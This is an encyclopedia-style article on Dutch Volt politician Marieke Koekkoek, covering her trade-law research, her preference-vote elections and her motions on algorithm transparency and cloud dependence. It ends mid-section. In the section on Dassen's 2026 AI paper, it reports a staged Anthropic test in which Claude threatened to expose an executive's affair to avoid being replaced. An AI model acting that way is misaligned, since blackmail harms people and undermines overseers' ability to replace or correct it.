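# Marieke Koekkoek: trade lawyer and Volt member of the Dutch House of Representatives, 2021–2025

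## Her legal training and research in trade law

Marieke Koekkoek, born in Amsterdam in 1989, is a Dutch lawyer and politician. Before entering politics, she mostly worked as a researcher in international trade law. She sat in the House of Representatives for the pro-European party Volt from March 2021 to November 2025. She handled the party's digital affairs, covering government algorithms, AI and Dutch dependence on American cloud services. In June 2026 she won a seat as a non-executive member of the board of Volt Europa, the European party that the Dutch Volt belongs to. She is not René Koekkoek, the Utrecht University historian who wrote *The Citizenship Experiment* (2019).

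The House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) is the directly elected chamber of the Dutch parliament and has 150 seats. Much of its work happens in standing committees, where members question the responsible minister about plans and reports the government has sent them. The Committee for Digital Affairs does this for digital policy, including AI. A member who wants more than an answer can file a motion, a short text in which the House asks the government to do something, usually during a short follow-up debate in the full chamber. The minister gives an opinion on the motion and the House votes. A motion that passes does not legally bind the government, but a minister who ignores one can expect questions about it. The House of Representatives' *Marieke Koekkoek* page lists her on 21 committees. This reflects the size of her party more than her range of interests, since Volt never had more than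 three members to divide the committees among.

Volt Netherlands, the Dutch branch of Volt Europa, dates from 2018. Volt set out to be one party with branches in many countries, whereas most European parties are alliances of national parties that write their own programmes. Volt ran in 16 EU countries in the 2024 European election, with deeper European integration and climate policy among its priorities, as Euronews reported in *Volt party elects Sophie IN ‘T Veld and the German Damian Boeselager* (2024). Koekkoek joined in 2018, according to her Volt Europa profile. In an interview that the legal news site Advocatie (2021) quoted after her election, she called the EU's institutions undemocratic and said that this had to change.

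### Studies, Leuven and the bar

Koekkoek took a bachelor's degree in Dutch law at Utrecht between 2008 and 2011. She then did two one-year master's programmes, one in International Trade and Investment Law at the University of Amsterdam and one in International Economic Law and Policy at the University of Barcelona. In October 2013 she moved to KU Leuven in Belgium as a doctoral researcher at its Centre for Global Governance Studies. According to the *Marieke Koekkoek* entry in FRIS, the Flemish research database, she stayed at the centre until March 2018 and then moved to the university's Institute for European Law, where she stayed until November 2019. She was last at the Institute for Private International Law, from April 2020 to 24 March 2021, a week before she took her seat in parliament.

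Koekkoek came to legal practice late. In 2019 she taught at the China-EU School of Law in Beijing, and that September she joined the Amsterdam office of the law firm Fieldfisher as a lawyer in training. Dutch lawyers in training are already admitted to the bar but work under a senior lawyer's supervision, normally for three years. She had done about eighteen months when she was elected to the House in 2021. Advocatie introduced her as a Fieldfisher lawyer, which was accurate but left out most of her career.

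Her doctorate came last, while she was in parliament. Geert van Calster, a professor of trade law and private international law at Leuven, lists her among his completed doctoral students in his CV on the European University Institute's site. He gives the date as 29 June 2024 and names Cedric Ryngaert, an international lawyer at Utrecht, as co-supervisor. Van Calster gives the dissertation's title as *Extraterritoriality and unilateral trade-related environmental measures in international trade law*, while Koekkoek, in the CV she filed for the 2026 Volt Europa board election, calls it *The Jurisdictional Conundrum of Trade Measures and Extraterritorial Effect*. The titles plainly describe the same subject, and Van Calster's may be an older working title.

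FRIS lists six publications under her name from 2015 to 2018, most of them about how far one country's rules can apply in another. She wrote with Ryngaert on the regulation of natural resources abroad, and with Axel Marx on a Californian law that requires large retailers and manufacturers to disclose what they do about forced labour among their suppliers. She and Brendan Van Alsenoy wrote about the 2014 *Google Spain* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice gave people a right to have search engines remove certain results for their name. The judgment left open whether a removal won in Europe should also apply to searches made elsewhere. Of her academic subjects, this is the closest to her later work in the House, where the reach of one country's law over data in another came up again in connection with American cloud providers.

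Two of the six papers differ somewhat in subject from the others. One is about low-skilled workers under the General Agreement on Trade in Services, a treaty that covers, among other things, people who temporarily cross a border to work. The other, written with Ines Willemyns, is about the consequences of Brexit in international economic law. She wrote the most recent of the six, *In Search of the Final Frontier* (2018), alone, and it contains her fullest published answer to the question behind her doctorate.

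### When may a state restrict imports because of how goods are made?

In the classic example, the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require their trawlers to protect sea turtles, which in practice meant fitting nets with a trapdoor through which turtles could escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

WTO members have broadly promised not to ban imports from one another and not to treat a foreign product worse than a similar one from home or from another member. Shrimp caught in nets with a trapdoor are the same at the border as shrimp caught in nets without one. Trade lawyers call a production method that leaves no trace in the product a "non-product-related process and production method". A ban on only one of the two kinds of shrimp therefore looks like a breach of those promises.

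The importing state then needs an exception. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods, allows restrictions for certain purposes, including conserving "exhaustible natural resources". The complaining countries took this phrase to mean resources such as minerals. In 1998 the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, held that the phrase also covers living species, so the United States had a recognised purpose.

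Agreeing that turtles deserve protection does not settle whether the United States should decide how a Thai crew fishes in Thai waters. The Appellate Body found a sufficient connection to the United States because the turtles migrate and the species also occur in American waters. It expressly declined to say whether Article XX contains a territorial limit in general. The United States still lost the first round because it had applied the ban unfairly. It expected other countries to copy its own programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. It then loosened the rules, and the Appellate Body accepted the revised version in 2001.

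The turtles made this an easy case because they swim between countries' waters. Trees stay where they are, but the EU's Timber Regulation still puts duties on anyone who sells wood in Europe in order to change how people log forests elsewhere. The EU's ban on seal products rests on a moral objection to how hunters kill seals, and in 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that such an objection can count even against hunting outside the EU. *Trade Commitments, Legitimate Regulation, and Extraterritoriality*, a 2025 article in the *Global Trade and Customs Journal*, describes the Appellate Body's rulings as a major shift because they permit, on conditions, rules aimed at production abroad. States may therefore often make such rules, but how far they may go remains unsettled.

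Koekkoek calls it well known that an inherent jurisdictional limit on trade measures exists, citing a paragraph of the shrimp decision where the Appellate Body left that question open. This slightly overstates what the rulings support, which matters a little because her project is to define a limit that the tribunal never confirmed.

### Her answer: coercion instead of territory

Koekkoek considers access to a large market a very effective way to get other states to change their standards. She therefore finds it too extreme to claim, as some trade lawyers do, that an import rule has no effect outside the territory of the state that makes it. Those lawyers see no problem, because no country has a duty to go on trading and an exporter who dislikes the rule can sell elsewhere.

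She gives more attention to a more common view, which she finds in the work of Erich Vranes and Barbara Cooreman, among others. They start from the measure's purpose and argue, roughly, that the more widely the world shares a concern, the further the rule may reach. Koekkoek thinks this confuses two objections to trade measures. One is that a measure is unilateral, meaning that a single state has set the standard without international backing. The other is that it is extraterritorial, meaning that the state has too weak a link with the people whose conduct it changes. A treaty that endorses the goal goes a long way towards answering the first objection, but does much less to show how far the rule should extend. Ranking goals by their worth would also fit badly with WTO law, which mostly leaves members free to choose their own goals and focuses on how they design and apply the measure.

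She proposes measuring coercion instead. By her definition, a trade rule has extraterritorial effect to the extent that it induces other states to act differently than they otherwise would have. This effect is a matter of degree, ranging from incidental foreign effects to impermissible coercion. She adds that WTO law treats coercion differently, because it ties a state's authority to its market, whereas general international law ties it to territory. Under WTO law, an effect on market access counts against a measure if others could not foresee it.

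But she also wants to bring in the general international law on jurisdiction, which governs when one state may regulate matters that touch another. This creates what she calls a "Catch-22 situation". The law on jurisdiction requires a genuine and substantial connection between the state and whatever it regulates, and a merely political or social interest is not enough. WTO law, however, protects members' freedom to act on such interests. Koekkoek adopts the trade lawyer Lorand Bartels's solution of replacing the substantial connection with a "legitimate state interest". She doubts that enough states have accepted this for it to be customary law already, so she relies on the interpretive principle that lawyers should read the different branches of international law as parts of one system.

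For this to work, WTO tribunals would have to change how they recognise a conflict between rules. They have tended to find one only where a state cannot obey both obligations. If one obligation is merely stricter than the other, they find no conflict, because the state can satisfy both by following the stricter one. The stricter obligation then prevails without anyone having weighed the interests behind it. Koekkoek objects that a definition chosen for its neutrality decides the outcome.

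For this weighing she proposes comity, an old idea that seventeenth-century Dutch jurists tried to give legal force. Under comity, a state considers foreign interests alongside its own when it decides how far its law should extend. She borrows from competition law, where courts have long dealt with cross-border conduct, and looks beyond governments to the exporters and consumers a measure affects. The test is whether they can still enjoy what they could legitimately expect under WTO rules. Those expectations may be social and political as well as economic, and non-binding declarations can serve as evidence of them.

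Koekkoek does not use this test to reach a verdict on shrimp, timber or seals, so readers have to guess the outcomes. In the shrimp case, it would presumably matter much less whether turtles visit American waters. A tribunal would look at how much warning Thai exporters had, whether they could meet the condition by their own methods, and whether a government could by then expect its trading partners to care about endangered species. The original ban does badly on those questions and the revised one rather better, which matches the Appellate Body's conclusions. Her approach has the advantage of reaching this result without relying on the turtles' migration, so it can also apply to timber.

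Koekkoek concedes that critics have long found comity vague, but she replies that the usual alternative, a fixed list of interests to balance, only looks objective and cannot adapt to new circumstances. She may be right about lists, but her defence of comity fits poorly with the rest of her argument. She has said that unforeseeable effects are what make a trade measure coercive, and an exporter would find it hard to foresee how a tribunal will interpret comity.

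She doubts that all WTO members would apply it reliably when they write their own laws. The WTO's committees could clarify the limits for everyone, but she admits that they have not done so for environmental standards. She therefore relies on judges, and defends an active role for them against the charge of judicial activism, arguing in part that WTO rulings do not formally bind later tribunals, so a mistake need not be permanent. This part of the proposal became harder to carry out in December 2019, about eighteen months after the article appeared, when the Appellate Body lost the quorum it needs to hear appeals because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. From then on, a government that lost before a WTO panel could usually stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear the case.

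## How she won, kept and lost her seat

Koekkoek left D66, a social-liberal and strongly pro-European party, for Volt in 2018. In an interview that Advocatie quoted after her first election, she said that Volt based its policies on science and on values such as inclusion and solidarity, while existing parties were stuck in old ideological frameworks. D66 made much the same complaint about its older rivals when it began in 1966, so this probably doesn't fully explain why she left. Volt differs more clearly from D66 in operating as a single party across borders.

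In *Electoral programme*, her 2026 statement for the Volt Europa board election, Koekkoek recalls starting out in the party's European and Dutch policy teams. She helped write Volt's programme for the 2019 European Parliament election and was 22nd on its Dutch list of candidates. Volt got 106,004 votes in the Netherlands, just under 2 per cent and about half of what it needed for a seat.

For the March 2021 House election she again worked on the programme, and this time she stood fourth on the list. She campaigned on LGBT rights and asylum. She wanted asylum procedures to be faster and asylum seekers to be able to work and learn Dutch while they waited for a decision. National polls mostly left Volt out until six weeks before the vote. By the last days some gave it as many as three seats, which would have left her just outside the House.

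### How preference votes work

A Dutch voter picks one candidate from one party's list. The vote counts towards the party's total, which determines how many seats the party gets. It also counts for the candidate personally, and this can change who fills those seats.

The Electoral Council, which certifies the results, first allocates seats to parties. It divides all valid votes by the 150 seats in the House to get the electoral quotient, the number of votes that earns one full seat. In 2021 there were 10,422,852 valid votes, according to Staatscourant's *Proces-verbaal van de verkiezingsuitslag van de Tweede Kamer* (2021), the Council's report in the government gazette, so the quotient was about 69,486. Volt won 252,480 votes, 3.63 times the quotient, which gave it three full seats.

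Rounding down left eleven seats over. The Council hands these out one at a time, each to the party that would have the most votes per seat if it got one more. Only parties with at least one full quotient qualify. Volt would have had 63,120 votes per seat with a fourth seat, but the last of the eleven went to D66, which had about 65,244 after receiving it. Volt missed a fourth seat by roughly 8,500 votes.

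The Council then looks at the candidates. Those with more than 25 per cent of the quotient, a threshold of 17,371 votes in 2021, get the party's seats first, whatever their place on its list. If several candidates pass the threshold, they take seats in order of votes received, from most to fewest. Any remaining seats go to the other candidates in list order.

Koekkoek received 37,093 votes in 2021, more than twice the threshold for winning a seat on preference votes. Ernst Boutkan, who was third on Volt's list, received 2,783. The party leader, Laurens Dassen, and the second candidate, Nilüfer Gündoğan, took two of Volt's seats, and Koekkoek took the third in Boutkan's place. She was one of only three members of the House who owed their seats to preference votes that year. She wrote on Twitter that she had mixed feelings, because Boutkan would have made a great member too. Another 8,500 votes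 for Volt would have got them both in. Boutkan became a policy officer for Volt's parliamentary group, and he held Koekkoek's seat temporarily from March to July 2023.

### The same rule in 2023 and 2025

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her place on the list | 4th | 2nd | 2nd |
| Votes for Volt | 252,480 | 178,802 | 116,468 |
| Electoral quotient, rounded | 69,486 | 69,552 | 70,480 |
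| Seats for Volt | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Preference threshold, rounded | 17,371 | 17,388 | 17,620 |
| Votes for Koekkoek | 37,093 | 38,747 | 30,132 |
| Her share of Volt's votes | 15% | 22% | 26% |

In the November 2023 election, Dassen got 97,999 votes and Koekkoek 38,747. Staatscourant's *Proces-verbaal van de uitslag van de verkiezing van de Tweede Kamer* (2024) lists both as winning on preference votes. That is formally correct, but Koekkoek would have had a seat anyway, because Volt won two seats and she was second on its list.

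The next election also came early. The cabinet fell on 3 June 2025, as the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van de commissie voor het onderzoek van de geloofsbrieven* (2025) recounts, and the country voted on 29 October. Volt won 116,468 votes, 1.65 times the electoral quotient, and got one seat. Koekkoek and Dassen both passed the preference threshold, she by more than 12,500 votes, but the seat went to Dassen because he had more votes. Staatscourant's *Proces-verbaal van het centraal stembureau met de uitslag van de verkiezing* (2025) gives him 55,089 votes and her 30,132.

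She would have kept her seat if she had beaten Dassen, which would have taken nearly 25,000 more personal votes, or if Volt had won one of the leftover seats. With a second seat, Volt would have had an average of 58,234 votes per seat. The Socialist Party took the last leftover seat with an average of about 66,528, so Volt was some 16,600 votes short.

A party's total vote determines how many seats it wins, and preference votes can only change which of its candidates get them. In 2025 the far-right PVV won 26 seats, enough to reach its 26th candidate, who had 233 votes. Koekkoek had about 130 times as many and lost her seat. This is less unfair than it sounds, because most PVV voters had picked the party's leader, Geert Wilders, and the system treats those votes as support for the whole list.

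Between 2021 and 2025 Volt lost more than half its votes, but Koekkoek lost only about a fifth of her own. In 2025 she did best in the Utrecht district, where nearly a third of Volt's voters chose her. In the other mainland districts, between about 20 and 28 per cent did.

Some of this was probably because she was the highest-placed woman on the list in both 2023 and 2025. In 2025 Volt's fourth candidate, Simone Ritzer, received 9,914 votes, more than seven times as many as the man directly above her, which suggests that many Volt voters were deliberately choosing a woman. This can't fully explain 2021, when Gündoğan was above Koekkoek on the list. Voters who had seen the late polls may have thought that Gündoğan was safe and that a vote for Koekkoek, in fourth place, could make a difference.

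### Two or three people for the whole House

A large party can give each committee its own spokesperson, and sometimes several. The VVD, the liberal-conservative party that won the 2021 election, had 34 members. Volt had three, who each spoke for the party on several subjects. Committee members can take part in their committee's debates but do not have to attend. Because debates often run at the same time, a small group has to miss many of them and rely on its staff for the rest. Voting is less of a problem, because in an ordinary vote by show of hands the House counts each group at full strength, however many of its members are in the room.

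In February 2022 Volt expelled Gündoğan from its parliamentary group after thirteen people had complained about her conduct. She filed a complaint for libel and defamation and went to court, which reinstated her because Volt had not followed proper procedure. Dassen apologised. He and Koekkoek then changed the group's rules and expelled her again in March, this time permanently. She kept her seat as an independent until the 2023 election. Volt fell from three seats to two in that election, but its group stayed the same size because Gündoğan had already left it.

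Koekkoek's main portfolios were digital affairs, rail, sustainability and agriculture, and human rights and the rule of law. Her research on import rules was related to sustainability and agriculture, although Dutch agriculture debates usually focus on domestic farming.

Volt had two of the House's 150 votes, so it needed other parties' support to pass anything. In late 2022, Koekkoek and Hülya Kat of D66 filed a motion asking the government to provide free period products to low-income households. It was Koekkoek's best-known success outside digital policy. People who cannot afford enough tampons or sanitary pads, a problem often called period poverty, may stay home from school or work, or use a product for longer than is safe.

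Kat was a useful partner because D66 belonged to the governing coalition. But D66 and Volt together held only 26 of the 76 seats needed for a majority in a full House, so they needed many votes from other parties. The House passed the motion, and in early December the press reported that free products would be available from the following year.

Koekkoek called the result a start and argued that period products should be free for everyone. Scotland had introduced such a scheme a few months earlier. The motion called for a scheme for low-income households, which still had to be funded from a budget. A scheme of this kind is cheaper than a universal one and easier to get through parliament, but it can miss people who are just above the income limit or too embarrassed to ask. A universal scheme also pays for people who can easily buy their own, but nobody has to prove they are poor to use it.

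### The 2023 programme

Koekkoek returned to the House on 5 July 2023, and the cabinet fell two days later. Volt put her in charge of the committee that wrote its programme for the November election, a job that normally takes parties many months. She had worked on the party's programmes since 2019.

Volt campaigned in that election for a federal Europe with its own constitution, government and prime minister, and for a European army. It wanted to replace short flights with a European network of fast trains, a policy that fell partly under her rail portfolio. At home it wanted to lower the voting age to 16 and enlarge the House from 150 members to 250.

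The last of these proposals would have helped Koekkoek. A House of 250 would have given small groups more people to cover the committees. It would also have lowered the quotient, the number of votes needed for a full seat. With the votes of 2025, the quotient would have fallen from about 70,480 to about 42,288. Volt's total would have been enough for two full seats, and Koekkoek would have kept hers.

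### From the House to the Volt Europa board

Her term ended on 11 November 2025, when she and 69 other members left the House. Dassen stayed on as Volt's only MP and had to cover every committee alone.

Seven months later, on 14 June 2026, Volt Europa's general assembly in Bratislava elected her to the party's European board. She is one of five non-executive members, who help supervise the people running the organisation day to day. The board also has two co-presidents and a treasurer.

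Koekkoek had made four promises in her campaign. She would ensure that Volt's representatives, from local councils to the European Parliament, had the resources, training and platform they needed. She would work to align their positions across countries on climate, digital rights and European federalism. She would also push for strategies to make the party more visible, and hold the executive team to account for its political and organisational goals.

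Only the last of these promises falls fully within a non-executive's job. The first three depend largely on money and staff that others manage, and she set no figures or deadlines for any of them, so members will find it hard to judge whether she kept them. She was at least well placed to promise support for elected representatives, having spent most of her time in the House in a group of two.

The Volt Europa board's collective target is 25 seats from at least seven countries in the 2029 European Parliament election, which Volt Europa describes as the minimum for forming its own political group. The Parliament's rules at the time of the 2024 election required 23 members from at least a quarter of the EU's countries. Volt is far from either figure, having won five seats in 2024, three in Germany and two in the Netherlands. It would also need to win seats in at least five countries where it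 had none.

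## Algorithms and AI in government decisions

Koekkoek's main position on AI was that the government should tell citizens when an algorithm or AI system helped decide their case, and explain the decision. In Dutch politics, "algorithm" covers both fixed rules that pick out unusual tax returns and AI models that have learned patterns from past cases. Dutch public bodies must give reasons for their decisions, and citizens can object, but people are unlikely to challenge a risk score if they don't know it played a part.

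The prosecution service has a tool, Preselect Recidive, that estimates how likely young people are to reoffend after coming into contact with the police. In the Committee for Digital Affairs on 28 January 2025, Jesse Six Dijkstra of the centrist party NSC said the estimate could decide whether a teenager went to Halt, a scheme that spares young offenders prosecution, or faced a criminal case and possibly a record. He added that nobody told the teenagers the tool existed. The official record, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2025), also contains the reply of Teun Struycken, the state secretary (junior minister) for legal protection.

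The investigative news site Follow the Money had reported that the tool's predictions often seemed to be wrong. Struycken acknowledged that research for his ministry had found shortcomings, and said that work on a better version had begun in late 2024. He stressed that prosecutors treat the score as advice, alongside other information, and make the decision themselves. That answers the charge that a machine decides who gets prosecuted, but a teenager wrongly rated as high-risk still couldn't dispute the prediction, because neither the teenager nor a lawyer would know it existed.

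### Her motion of October 2024

Koekkoek had filed a motion on this problem on 10 October 2024 with Stephan van Baarle of DENK, a party that campaigns against discrimination, and Barbara Kathmann of the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. *Motie van het lid Koekkoek c.s* (Koekkoek, Van Baarle and Kathmann, 2024) began by stating that public bodies were increasingly using algorithms and AI systems for decisions about citizens, often without telling them in the decision. It added that no law explicitly required public bodies to disclose or explain this use. The House had already asked for such a duty, it noted, and the government was taking this up in its revision of the General Administrative Law Act, which sets general rules for how public bodies make decisions.

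They then asked the government to urge public bodies, ahead of the new duty, to state in decisions concerning citizens if they had used an algorithm or AI system. They also asked the government to report to the House every six months on how this was going.

This was a modest interim measure. Public bodies could ignore the urging, and those that complied only had to say that they had used an algorithm, without naming it or explaining its effect. The request was also very broad. Software plays some part in a great many government letters, and adding a standard sentence to all of them would tell people little. The six-monthly reports were probably more useful, since they give the House a regular occasion to ask which public bodies are complying.

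### The debate of 28 January 2025

Koekkoek asked for more in January. She opened with recent headlines about an unreliable algorithm that labelled young people as future criminals, discriminatory fraud checks on students, and municipalities' use of face scans for passport applications. The algorithm had reminded her, as it did Six Dijkstra, of *Minority Report*, a film in which the police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. The government had promised transparency and action against discrimination, but she saw little of either in practice.

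Much of her speech was about the Algorithm Register, the government's public list of algorithms that public bodies use. The register grew out of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. In a 2021 motion, Klaver, Azarkan and colleagues asked the government to set up a register showing which algorithms it used, for what purpose and with what data. The register opened at the end of 2022, but registration was voluntary.

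Koekkoek reminded the committee that the House had adopted a motion more than three years earlier to make the algorithm register compulsory. She didn't name the motion, but her description fits one filed by Dassen, Leijten and colleagues (2021), so she was almost certainly following up a request by her own party leader. She complained that the previous and current cabinets had both said they would wait for the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Van Baarle and Kathmann (2023) had also filed a motion asking the government to require registration of all high-risk algorithms that year, whatever happened to the AI Act. By then, ministries had reported 86 algorithms to the Court of Audit, while the register held 28.

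Koekkoek said that by January 2025 the register had 600 algorithms, only 2 per cent of those that directly affect citizens. She said the government used an estimated 16,000 algorithms in total.

These figures can't all be right. Six hundred is 3.75 per cent of 16,000. If 600 were 2 per cent of the algorithms that directly affect citizens, there would be 30,000 of those alone, nearly twice the estimated total. She had apparently combined numbers from different sources. Kathmann attributed the 2 per cent to the Open State Foundation, a group that campaigns for open government, and applied it to all government algorithms. The PVV member Valize, who chaired the meeting, attributed the 16,000 to a cautious estimate published in the newspaper *de Volkskrant* the day before.

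Valize had also checked the register and found 721 entries, up from the 340 that the government had reported the previous April. Koekkoek's percentage may have been out of date, since 340 is about 2 per cent of 16,000, while 721 is 4.5 per cent. In the follow-up debate on 20 February, the DENK member Ergin gave the figure as 4 per cent, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*. Members of the Senate (Eerste Kamer) cited the Court of Audit's finding that 5 per cent of high-risk systems were in the register. Zsolt Szabó, the state secretary for digitalisation, said that nobody knew how many algorithms with a significant impact the government had. Koekkoek's percentage was therefore unreliable, but her complaint holds on any of these estimates.

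She asked Szabó whether he would make registration compulsory by law. He agreed that the register was important and still too empty, and said he would return to the question around the summer. He doubted that a law would be enough. He had taken part in debates about making digital services accessible as a member of the House twenty years earlier, and was annoyed that many were still hard to use despite legislation in 2018.

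Koekkoek also asked whether the government should tell citizens, with every decision that affects them, whether it had used an algorithm and what kind. If Szabó disagreed, she asked how he reconciled that with the duty to give reasons in the revised General Administrative Law Act. He replied that the existing duty did not explicitly cover algorithms, and promised to report on possible legislation by about April.

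She next asked the government to publish algorithms where possible, so that academics and journalists could examine them. Szabó agreed, but he was referring to the register, which mostly describes algorithms. Open State Foundation's *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024) distinguishes these levels of transparency on a five-star scale. As Kathmann explained it, an algorithm earns one star if the government has published it, and more as it becomes explained, checked, testable and finally open. Szabó said that existing policy mainly matched the first two stars. Outsiders would usually need an algorithm to have at least the fourth star, for being testable, to find out whether it discriminates.

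Szabó rejected Koekkoek's proposal to give everyone in the EU free use of algorithms and datasets developed with public money, because companies often own the algorithms that governments use. She also asked about progress against discrimination that officials unknowingly build into systems, but he gave no direct answer. The interior minister had told her that institutional racism could occur in digital systems, usually in those that select people or assess risk.

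Her longest exchange was with Struycken, about funding for the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which supervises the use of personal data and coordinates the supervision of algorithms. The authority had a budget of 49 million euros and had asked for 111 million. Struycken said that its budget had doubled in five years, exceeded those of comparable regulators elsewhere in the EU, and fell within the range that the consultancy KPMG had calculated for its existing tasks. Koekkoek asked him for a written explanation rather than more money, because the cabinet and the authority contradicted each other and the House has to approve the budget. She suggested that the explanation could include options showing what each set of tasks would cost. Struycken promised figures for any new tasks under the AI Act and a response to the authority's own evaluation, but repeatedly refused to commit to the letter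 she wanted.

In her closing remarks she complained that too many answers pointed to a later date or another committee. She warned that the House's goodwill could turn into frustration, and that members would then try to force the government to act.

### What the government did next

Koekkoek did not speak in the follow-up debate in February, where Kathmann and Six Dijkstra filed their own motion. They asked the government to always tell citizens when automated or partly automated risk selection had led to a decision about them, and to explain in the letter how to object or complain. The Tweede Kamer adopted the motion unanimously. It was narrower than Koekkoek's because it covered only risk selection, but its sponsors asked the government to do more than urge. It also avoided putting a meaningless notice on every letter.

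Szabó had promised Koekkoek an answer by April, but it came from his successor, Eddie van Marum, on 11 July 2025. *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025) reported on a public consultation that had drawn sixteen responses, with broad support for more openness about individual decisions. A group of academics had proposed adding a sentence to the Act's duty to give reasons, which would require a public body that used an algorithm to explain in plain language which data it had used and which decision rules it had applied. This is close to what Koekkoek wanted, and much more useful to someone with an objection than a bare notice.

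Van Marum said more was necessary but committed only to investigating changes to the Act, with expert meetings and a study of what citizens need to know. He discussed three other motions on the subject and the promise to Koekkoek, but did not mention her motion of October 2024. He explained that the bill then in preparation would change the duty to give reasons, but would not deal specifically with algorithms or include the transparency proposals. In October Koekkoek had asked for an interim measure until there was a new legal duty, and nine months later the government had not drafted that duty.

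The register grew to 1,000 algorithms, according to a second letter from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, dated 9 September 2025. That would be about 6 per cent of 16,000.

### Is existing law enough?

Six Dijkstra shared Koekkoek's aim but was less sure about new legislation. In his reading, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already entitles citizens to know when an algorithm partly determines a decision about them. The government almost never told them, and he hesitated to add rules when public bodies were not following the existing ones. He was, however, preparing a bill to set a standard for testing risk-profiling algorithms.

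The Data Protection Authority had advised that risk selection needs no specific law if it affects people only after a human has meaningfully reviewed the case. Its other conditions include that public bodies regularly check for discrimination and sufficiently inform the people concerned about the selection. A government that met all the conditions would already be doing much of what Koekkoek asked for.

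Ergin doubted that the authority had read European law strictly enough. He pointed to the *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. On that reasoning, a decision may count as automated even if a human signs it. Szabó said he assumed that the authority knew European law and promised a written reply.

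Enforcement alone would also leave gaps. Van Marum noted in July that the transparency rules in the GDPR and the AI Act do not cover every decision that involves an algorithm. The GDPR does not apply to prosecutors handling criminal cases, which fall under a separate EU directive. Struycken accepted that Preselect Recidive should meet the authority's conditions anyway. But a general duty to disclose in Dutch administrative law might not cover the tool either, because many prosecution decisions fall outside that law. Preselect Recidive, which had alarmed Six Dijkstra and Koekkoek, therefore probably needs its own rule.

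Other objections were more practical. Vermeer, of the farmers' party BBB, worried that the tax authority would teach people how to evade its checks. Kathmann replied that it could tell people it had selected them and save some details for the objection procedure. Vermeer also doubted that people would learn much from a list of algorithms without the databases behind them. Kathmann herself said that only 9 per cent of Dutch people knew what an algorithm register was. If so, even a complete register would reach few of the people affected by the algorithms, and Koekkoek's idea of putting the information in the decision itself seems the better part of her proposal.

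### Advanced AI and the AI Act

In the January 2025 debate, Koekkoek spoke about the government's existing systems, many of which are fairly simple. She mentioned the AI Act only as an excuse for delay and did not discuss the most advanced AI systems or people losing control of them.

The committee had held a more general debate on AI on 25 January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. Koekkoek said she would be late because of a debate in the full chamber. When the chair later asked, nobody had heard from her, and the first round closed without her. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023) does not list her among the four members present, so she evidently never arrived. Volt's group had only two members at the time, but most of the larger parties were missing too.

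Micky Adriaansens, the minister of economic affairs, argued in that debate for keeping to common EU rules. She thought that stricter Dutch requirements would damage the country's position in the long run, even if they served human rights. That concern is reasonable for rules on companies that sell across Europe, but it is a weaker reason to delay a compulsory register for Dutch public bodies, which have no foreign competitors.

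### Dassen's AI paper of 2026

Volt's most detailed proposals on AI came after Koekkoek had left the House. On 25 June 2026, Laurens Dassen submitted a policy paper, *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, with a covering letter (Dassen, 2026, *Geleidende brief*). In the paper, he argues that AI is developing much faster than democratic control over it and that parliament shows an alarming lack of urgency.

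Dassen begins with a test in which the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude access to a fictional company's e-mails. Claude discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. Dassen presents this as an example of loss of control, and asks what would happen if such a system ran the electricity grid. His explanation is somewhat confused, because he writes that Claude did exactly what its makers had designed it to do, and then that it developed a goal nobody had given it. The test supports his more basic point that a model can act against its users in pursuit of a goal, but a staged scenario can't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

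Dassen wants a worldwide ban on AI that threatens human dignity, and a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. To make such agreements enforceable, he proposes building a mechanism into AI chips that would let inspectors check where and how the chips are used. He wants companies such as the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML to help develop it. He also proposes criminal liability for breaking AI rules, an expert council to advise the government, and retraining funded by a tax on companies that replace workers with AI.

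He also wants a stricter AI Act and objects to the EU's agreement in May 2026 to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems. In January 2025 Szabó had told the House that those rules would start in August 2026. The postponement weakens the case for having waited for them before making the register compulsory.

The cabinet saw no need for the European AI summit that Dassen had called for. *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Dassen* (Dassen, 2026) asked the cabinet on 2 July to press the president of the European Council for one anyway. The paper had also called on the cabinet to introduce an AI tax, but in a second motion that day Dassen asked only for a study of how such a tax could soften the shock of job losses.

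## European alternatives to American cloud services

Koekkoek's other main subject in digital policy was the government's dependence on American cloud providers. Organisations that use the cloud rent storage, computing power or software that another company runs in its own data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this market in Europe, and are often called hyperscalers because of their size. Koekkoek wanted the Netherlands and Europe to have digital autonomy, meaning that they could run essential digital services without depending on foreign suppliers.

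She set out her case in a debate of the full chamber on 13 March 2025, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Migraties van overheids-ICT naar het buitenland*. The debate was about two planned moves to American providers. The first was the move of civil servants' digital workplaces. In the second, SIDN, the independent foundation that manages internet addresses ending in .nl, wanted to move its registration system to Amazon.

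### Her argument

Koekkoek said that the Netherlands had long underestimated the risk of foreign cloud providers. People had worried about privacy but had little reason to doubt American intentions. She thought they now had reason to, and mentioned the threat to cut Ukraine off from the satellite internet service Starlink and the possibility that the International Criminal Court in The Hague would have to stop using Microsoft.

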